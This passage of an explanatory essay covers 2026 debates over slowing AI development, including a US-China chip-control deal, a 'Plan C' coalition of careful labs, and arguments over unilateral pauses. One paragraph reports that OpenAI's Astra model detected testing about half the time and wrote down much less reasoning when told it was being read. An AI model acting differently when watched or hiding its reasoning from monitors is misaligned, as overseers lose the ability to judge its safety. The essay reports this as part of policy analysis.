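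Lifland's main objection was that Amodei expected too much from a slowdown inside the United States. Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, so no American law could allow enough time unless China slowed down too. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China it was serious, and then negotiate. Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first. They disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is. A domestic speed limit might be enough if the problem takes a year of careful work, but if it takes ten, the limit would use up the American lead and leave the problem unsolved. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, wanted to go further by banning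 superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project had published its preferred deal in July 2026 as Plan A, a year-by-year scenario that runs to 2040, in which the United States makes only good choices and every other country acts in its own interest. In the scenario's central event, the United States and China create a joint system for regulating AI, which both governments design on the assumption that the other will cheat if it can. Alexander, who wrote some of the text but chose not to be listed as a co-author, explained the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten.

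1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make.
2. They trace the existing chips through customer records and the size and power use of data centres.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work.

The group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a government using the hidden 1.5% to train a military AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The hidden chips would matter more if the deal slowed everyone else more. If it let only a tenth of a country's audited chips work on new models, the hidden chips would equal about 15% of that tenth. Hidden chips would pose the same problem for Buterin's weekly signatures.

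Alexander gives this as one reason not to go too slowly. Another is that chips and algorithms keep improving, so university computers might one day be able to train a dangerous model, and nobody could audit every university. He sees the agreement's collapse as the largest risk. The nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted decades before they lapsed, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A therefore aims to finish within a decade or two. That is sensible planning, but it weakens the incentive to comply because, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a government that sees the end approaching has less to lose by cheating.

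No higher authority can punish either government for a breach. Each can respond only by leaving the deal and resuming the race, so the plan depends on auditors noticing cheating early. The group thinks China might accept because it shares many American fears about AI and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie. The United States would have to give up its lead, and the scenario assumes a wise American president who would agree to that. In practice, by the end of September the White House had secured a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, while rejecting a slowdown at home.

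Every other country would be outside the deal, including Taiwan, where many of the chips come from. Two governments that control the supply of an essential product and sell it only to licensed customers have the powers of a cartel, whatever their purpose, and Buterin's warning about groups that coordinate against a broader group applies to them too. Alexander does not discuss this comparison in his introduction, so it is an inference. His case depends on the alternative being worse for people outside the deal as well, because a catastrophe would spread beyond the countries that caused it.

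If China refused and seemed determined to race, Lifland's Plan B would be for the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down. This would still require a government willing to restrain its own companies. Alexander and Buterin's dispute that year was over Plan C, in which safety-minded laboratories would have to use their own lead to buy time.

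## Alexander and Buterin on a coalition of safety-minded laboratories, 2026

Plans A and B both need a government willing to restrain its own companies. At the end of October 2026, in *Against SURA*, Alexander defended a fallback in case no government does. Companies that take the dangers of AI seriously would keep their lead over companies that don't, and use it to make AI safe. He was arguing against people who wanted the careful companies to stop at once. Four weeks later, in *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) replied that the fallback was the exact opposite of ideas he had learned from Alexander, whom he had counted among his "top-five heroes" since his teens. Buterin said he had only medium confidence in his own argument, and thought anyone more confident than that about the future of AI was "totally crazy".

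### How Plan C would work

Alexander sorts plans for surviving advanced AI into two groups. In a long reply published on 2 November, Mowshowitz explains that Plan A covers every plan that works towards a global pause, including the American–Chinese deal that the AI Futures Project described under that name, and Plan C covers everything else. The version of Plan C in dispute depends on companies that Alexander calls "alignment-pilled", meaning they are convinced that alignment (making an AI system act on human values) is hard and urgent. Buterin summarises it in four steps.

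1. The alignment-pilled companies race, and widen their lead over the others as much as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves. By then there may be only one such company.
3. They turn all their effort to making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

How long the pause can last depends on who joins it. Suppose Laboratory A is six months ahead of the nearest careless company, and Laboratory B, which is as careful as A, is two months ahead of the same company. A has just reached the point where the next step would be dangerous.

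| What the careful laboratories do | Months they can study a system at the edge of danger |
|---|---|
| A and B both stop at that point | 6 |
| A stops there, and B goes on past it | 4 |
| A has left the field, and B stops there | 2 |
| Both have left the field | 0 |

A is four months ahead of B and six months ahead of the careless company, so a pact between A and B adds two months to what A could manage alone. If A left the field, B would take four months to reach A's position and then have only two months before the careless company arrived. This is the main argument against asking the leading careful company to quit.

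But in every row the careless company reaches the dangerous point after six months, so staying in the race does not postpone the danger in this example. It gives careful people more time to study a strong system beforehand. Plan C therefore works only if a month with a nearly superintelligent system is worth much more than a month with a weaker one. Amodei had made a similar assumption in his September essay.

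The time for the pause may be near. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #193* that Anthropic warned in the revised filing for its share sale that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's account of how the months of research might succeed. Researchers would combine ordinary, imperfect techniques until AI systems were good enough to take over alignment research, and would hope that the systems' good behaviour then became self-reinforcing. They would need to know whether a system was safe. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, the podcast host Rodriguez (2026) describes how hard this was with OpenAI's Astra model, which could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. When they told it that somebody was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. By her account, the testers told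 OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Laboratories in a Plan C pause would face the same uncertainty with a more capable model and a deadline.

### The case against stopping alone

Alexander coined the name SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", for the view that this is the only ethical course, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Mowshowitz quotes his three-part definition.

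- Careful companies have a moral duty to stop, whether or not they expect the race to go on without them.
- Careful employees should quit, whatever their job, even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors.
- Careful countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on their own, even if other countries keep racing.

Buterin defines SURA more narrowly. In his version, a person at a frontier AI company who believes it is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave immediately, then explain the danger to the press and governments. He does not mention countries. A reader could accept Buterin's SURA and reject most of Alexander's, so the two are partly arguing about different proposals.

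Alexander's main argument is that the two groups of plans need different things. A global pause needs public awareness, well-informed politicians and technology for verifying compliance, while Plan C needs careful people inside the companies. He supports a global pause as the best outcome, but he thinks it probably won't happen, and that in many of the futures where humanity survives, it does so through Plan C. He therefore wants people to work for the pause while preparing Plan C as a fallback. He thinks SURA sacrifices the fallback to improve the odds of the pause.

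If a global pause succeeds with probability a, and Plan C succeeds with probability c when the pause fails, the chance of a good outcome is a + (1 − a)c. Suppose a SURA campaign raises a from 10% to 15% but lowers c by a sixth.

| | Global pause succeeds | Plan C succeeds if the pause fails | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising Plan C, no SURA campaign | 10% | 60% | 64% |
| Promising Plan C, SURA campaign | 15% | 50% | 57.5% |
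| Poor Plan C, no SURA campaign | 10% | 12% | 20.8% |
| Poor Plan C, SURA campaign | 15% | 10% | 23.5% |

The same campaign does harm if Plan C is promising and good if it isn't. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who holds some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is close to hopeless, at least under Plan C; that racing to superintelligence is evil in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help raise awareness and win a pause. Three of these beliefs change the expected results. Someone who thinks racing is evil in itself would refuse to race even if the expected results favoured it.

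Alexander also thinks SURA would hurt the campaign for a global pause. His earlier Astral Codex Ten dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, suggests one way this could happen. A supporter keeps proposing a pause that America and China would both observe and inspect, and an opponent keeps objecting that a unilateral pause would let China win. The supporter replies that he doesn't think a unilateral pause would work either. If many of his allies began campaigning for one, the opponent's objection would be more reasonable.

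Alexander is optimistic about Plan C's chances. In an exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, he said that a really good version, which he called Plan C+, had a better than 90% chance of working. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect that a coalition could solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander explained that he puts the overall risk of an AI catastrophe at 25%, and that he thinks the risk under a really good Plan C+ would be a little less than half that, because it would be a much better situation than he expects.

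The 90% figure mostly reflects Alexander's view that alignment is fairly tractable, which is what he and Habryka disagree about, so it is not an independent estimate of the plan. Somebody who put the overall risk at 80% and halved it in the same way would give Plan C+ a 60% chance. The figure is also for the plan at its best, and Mowshowitz thinks the laboratories would very likely carry it out badly, judging by how they work now.

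### Objections from other safety writers

Mowshowitz agreed that a global pause is the best outcome but an unlikely one, and that a large share of the good outcomes come through Plan C, which he called Alexander's strongest point. He also agreed that Plan C would suffer if every careful person left the industry. But he denied that this settles what one person should do, since a single researcher who resigns in public removes very little safety expertise from a company and may attract a lot of attention. He expected reasonable forms of SURA to help a global pause, and probably Plan C too. The world may need to prepare for both outcomes without every campaigner having to do so.

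Mowshowitz also rejected Alexander's account of the opposition, in which rationalists and effective altruists had reached a consensus in favour of SURA. He replied that even a weak version, with some fallback attached, was a minority position, and that the full version was rare.

Mowshowitz said he does not normally judge acts by fixed rules, but that racing to build something that might kill everyone looked wrong by most of them. He allowed that a person might weigh the consequences and do it anyway, as long as they did not pretend it was innocent. Alexander had compared working at a frontier laboratory to using its products, which Mowshowitz thought was the old excuse that somebody else would do the evil thing anyway. Mowshowitz's 2019 essay on Moloch had criticised the same instinct.

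By Mowshowitz's account, Alexander thinks that AI models acquire something like virtue by learning to imitate people. Mowshowitz replied that this would mean a model trained only to imitate human text is virtuous until its makers corrupt it with further training, an idea he found highly misleading. He also thought that solving alignment might not be enough, because current plans for what to do with the resulting AIs could still end in disaster.

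The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) made the most practical objection in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, accusing Alexander of attacking a version of the unilateral pause that its best defenders don't hold. In Irving's version, a leading laboratory announces that it has stopped research on more capable models and moves the staff to alignment and to its existing products. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that suits everybody, and offers to adapt the definition so that others can join. If nobody joins, the laboratory resumes training.

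Such a company does not meet Alexander's definition of SURA because it has a plan in case the race continues. Lifland's proposal for an American pause does not meet it either, because it has Plan B as a fallback.

Irving's laboratory would risk part of its lead by pausing. If it has a six-month lead and pauses for two months, it loses at most two months if nobody follows. Suppose the whole field would gain a year if others did follow. The pause is then worth attempting if the chance of that is better than one in seven. Anthropic recently delayed its main training run and no rival visibly matched it, which suggests that the chance may be low. But Anthropic postponed only one run, by about six weeks, and continued its other research, so the delay hardly tested the idea.

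Irving also disputed Alexander's game theory, pointing out that a company which promised to pause if its rivals did would have to decide whether they had really paused. The evidence would be ambiguous, and companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence. A laboratory that pauses unconditionally does not have to make this judgement, although companies would seem more willing to make a conditional promise, which requires nothing of them until others act. Plan C has the same difficulty, because its members must agree on when the critical moment has come and on whether the others have stopped.

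### What Buterin learned from Alexander

In this essay, Buterin draws on Alexander's ethics. He names three of Alexander's pieces from the 2010s, *In Favor of Niceness, Community and Civilization*, *I Can Tolerate Anything Except The Outgroup* and *Guided by the Beauty of our Weapons*. He says that ideas like theirs affected him deeply and became central to his own philosophy. He traces these ideas to the Golden Rule and Immanuel Kant: people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

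*Guided by the Beauty of our Weapons* applies the rule to arguments. Alexander calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon, meaning it works better for people who are right. He calls violence and emotional rhetoric symmetric because they work equally well for either side. People who rely on symmetric weapons may win, but only "by coincidence".

Buterin adds what he calls a second level of morality. Children learn that evil means pursuing selfish goals at other people's expense, but he thinks this misses conflicts in which both sides are sincere. He quotes the presenter of a Chinese podcast about the Bitcoin block size war, who describes a collision between two ideals, each with loyal believers, in which one must die for the other to survive. Buterin asks what follows if most human conflicts are like this. Someone who shows no mercy because he is certain he is right may be attacking people with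 equally good reason to think they are right, and from the outside he looks much like a selfish person.

A lead in AI is a symmetric weapon by this definition, since careless companies can use it just as well as careful ones. Alexander replies that the research done during the lead is asymmetric, because only a company that cares about alignment would stop at the critical moment and spend six months on it. Whether Plan C counts as a "beautiful weapon" therefore depends on whether the careful companies do stop.

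Alexander's earlier and later views also differ less sharply than Buterin suggests. Plan C conflicts with the essays in which Alexander asks people to let their opponents speak, but it is much closer to *Meditations on Moloch*, which Buterin does not list with the other three. In that 2014 essay, Alexander had already put his hope in building a friendly superintelligence first. That superintelligence, which he called the Gardener, had no corporate owner, whereas Plan C has several possible owners. Alexander held both sets of views in the 2010s, and Buterin had learned from the first and spent years looking for alternatives to the second.

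### Large and small coalitions

Buterin thinks the AI scene around San Francisco has shifted from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. Judging by how he uses the terms, a large coalition is one nearly anyone could accept and join, and a small one is a trusted few who intend to win on behalf of everyone else. He blames the shift for an "accelerationist jingoism" that has crude and refined forms.

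Buterin compares a post by Suhail, an American technology entrepreneur, with Alexander's description of Plan C. He describes the post as openly domineering and finds Alexander's description wise, careful and sincere, but he thinks they amount to the same plan. In both, the reasoning is that powerful AI is dangerous and the plan's supporters are the good people, so they must build it first. Alexander's version does include a pause that a jingoist would probably leave out, and if the companies keep to it, the plans are different. Until the critical moment, though, an outsider would see no difference in what the two groups do.

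Buterin's rule is to consider what would happen if everyone acted this way. If an American and a Chinese group of laboratories each believed they were the careful ones and followed Plan C, each would aim to be six months ahead of the other. They couldn't both succeed. Each would have to hurry as long as the other did, and neither would reach the point where it was supposed to stop and do the research. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, two evenly matched teams that regard each other's success as no better than a disaster cut their precautions by half. Plan C lowers enmity within a coalition but may raise it between coalitions.

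Buterin also objects to how people in the American laboratories talk about foreign ones. Several Chinese companies release models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, and American critics accuse some of them of "distillation attacks", training their models on the answers of American ones. Buterin sympathises with these companies and finds it hard to take the insult seriously, partly for historical reasons. In the nineteenth century, people outside Europe learned what it meant to face industrialised opponents when they had not industrialised themselves. Someone who expects AI to bring a change of that size will naturally want everyone to share it, and will see a small group that keeps its lead as deciding who becomes a second-class citizen.

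Buterin's evidence for a general shift in the AI scene is thinner. Alexander described nearly the reverse, with too many people telling the companies to stop. Both may be right about different people. AI laboratory staff and investors need not think like LessWrong users, who had given Irving's criticism of Alexander a high score of 438 points. If so, Alexander was defending Plan C against his own readers, while Buterin was replying to people who had never needed persuading.

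### Plan C and the tests for collusion

Buterin's essays of 2019 and 2020 suggest three questions about any coordinating group: who is outside it, whether the outsiders can retaliate, and whether those who decide suffer the consequences of a bad decision. The essays predate Plan C, so the answers here are inferences from how the plan would work.

Almost everyone is outside the coalition, but this matters little during the pause. The public has to wait for some products and, as with any pact to slow down, gains if the danger is large enough. A joint pause by the leading companies would also carry the same antitrust risk as the agreements Amodei proposed in September.

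The release matters much more. A safe AI does not by itself stop a careless company from releasing a dangerous one a month later. To end the danger, the safe AI would have to prevent other companies from finishing theirs, or protect the world from whatever they built. An AI that could prevent them would be a singleton with values chosen by the coalition. An AI that only protected people would be closer to Buterin's programme, and could leave room for more than one developer. Plan C could lead to either result, and people outside the coalition would have very different reasons to fear each.

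Outsiders also have few ways to undo a bad decision. Steem's users could fork the blockchain and MolochDAO's members could ragequit, but nobody outside a laboratory can copy an unreleased model, and nobody can withdraw from a world that contains a superintelligence. Before the model's release, governments could intervene, rivals could try to catch up, and employees could leave and speak out.

The last of these is SURA as Buterin defines it. One of his barriers to collusion was that a member or employee might expose the plan. If careful employees never quit, outsiders lose one of their few sources of warning. But employees have to work at a laboratory to learn anything worth exposing, and their information goes out of date after they leave. Alexander's advice to stay and Buterin's support for leaving are therefore compatible if people stay until they learn something that the public needs to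 know.

Unlike the sellers in a price-fixing cartel, members of the coalition would be harmed by their own mistakes, since a catastrophe would kill them too. This gives them a strong reason to be careful, but they would bear only a tiny part of the total harm and would gain much more from success than anybody else.

The race model can represent how this affects the final decision. Suppose the coalition's AI would be safe with probability s, and a rival's would be safe with probability r if the coalition held back. The coalition values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, so it gains from releasing its AI if s is greater than r(1 − e). People who don't care who succeeds would want it released only if s is greater than r. If e is one half and the rival has a 60% chance of building a safe system, the coalition would release one with a 31% chance of being safe.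 The gap between the two thresholds is smaller if the rival is very unlikely to succeed. If r is 2%, the coalition's threshold is 1%, compared with 2% for people who don't care who succeeds. Plan C assumes that rivals are very unlikely to succeed, and the people making that judgement would gain from it.

Buterin's "skin in the game" principle can't work for a catastrophe that kills everyone. It would have to apply earlier, for example through penalties for a company that breaks its promise to pause. Another safeguard, similar to his proposal for weekly signatures for AI chips, would be to divide control of the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) among bodies in several countries, so that no company could run or release the model alone.

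### If the careful developers leave

The lake example in Alexander's 2014 essay raises an equally hard question for Buterin about what would keep other developers from continuing if the careful ones stopped. Rodriguez writes that no company wants to slow down first because each week it holds back, its competitors can release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could loosen its precautions if a rival released a dangerous system without similar ones.

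Alexander pressed this point in his answer to Buterin on X, part of which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander said his first choice was a mutual pause by everyone, including governments, and his second was a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree on one. But he saw no reason why people should press the better side to surrender if a fair bargain fails, and he offered four comparisons.

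- He thinks both American parties are full of bad people, yet he would not ask Democratic candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win.
- Countries should do everything they can to avoid war, but Ukraine should not surrender alone.
- A treaty to abolish nuclear weapons would be good, but no country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs.
- He hates Twitter but stays on it, and doesn't ask honest people to leave it to the dishonest ones.

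He admitted that none of these was perfect. Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, proposed others. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. In another, firing more than a hundred nuclear weapons would cause human extinction. One country builds enough to blackmail the world, and another builds its own stockpile to blackmail the world first. Pace asked whether a government that had stopped the first plot ought to reward the second.

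Each set of comparisons assumes an answer to the main question, which is how likely the careful coalition is to build a safe superintelligence. Ukraine's army threatens Russia's army, and a Ukrainian victory would not put the rest of humanity at risk. Pace's second stockpile is dangerous whoever owns it. The coalition's position is closer to Ukraine's if its chance of success is 90%, as Alexander believes of Plan C at its best, and closer to Pace's cases if the chance is 10%. The nuclear comparison has a further weakness, because a country can keep a deterrent for decades without using it, while Plan C ends when the coalition releases its AI.

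The lake also differs from the AI race in a way that supports Buterin's argument. A fish farmer who leaves changes the water by only one part in a thousand, while a leading AI developer who leaves may slow everybody behind it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. They can train on the answers of American models, copy methods that others have shown to work and use the same training material more cheaply. The article estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not follow so closely.

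This changes the earlier example of the two laboratories, in which the careless company reached the dangerous point in six months whatever the careful ones did. Suppose it would need nine months with nobody to follow. If A and B both left, the danger would arrive three months later, but the world would lose the six months in which they could have studied a system at the edge of danger. The better choice depends on whether nine months of work on weaker systems, by researchers no longer busy racing, would teach more than six months with a stronger one.

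But the slipstream also helps Plan C. A coalition that kept its best model secret during the pause would give its followers little to copy, so a six-month lead might last longer. ChinaTalk makes the same argument about American companies that delay their releases, since their Chinese followers would have fewer new models to learn from. However, it treats American laboratories as one group and discusses only Chinese competitors. The nearest careless competitor might be another American company, which can hire away a rival's staff.

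In the race model, with µ and e both at 1 and no team knowing anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 80% with five teams and 67% with three. Two departures would therefore reduce the risk if all five teams were alike. But if the two most careful teams left, the remaining three would be more reckless on average than the original five. Because the model assumes identical teams, it can't show which effect would be larger.

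Buterin asks how he would pursue safety if he were more convinced that superintelligence was coming and more opposed to open weights, but kept the ethics he learned from Alexander. The programme he has built since 2023 offers such a person two things. One is a brake on AI chips, which would stop careful and careless developers together but needs governments to agree, so it belongs with the plans for a global pause. The other is defences against engineered diseases and computer attacks. These need no such agreement, but they take years to build, and nobody knows whether they would hold against a superintelligence.

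The researchers whom Alexander would like to keep inside the laboratories are among the people best placed to develop vaccines, secure software and methods of inspecting AI systems. If they left to do this, Plan C would lose staff, but a global pause would be easier to verify and a failed pause would be less deadly. Irving's laboratory would get part of this benefit without resignations by moving its own staff to alignment work while it waited to see who followed.
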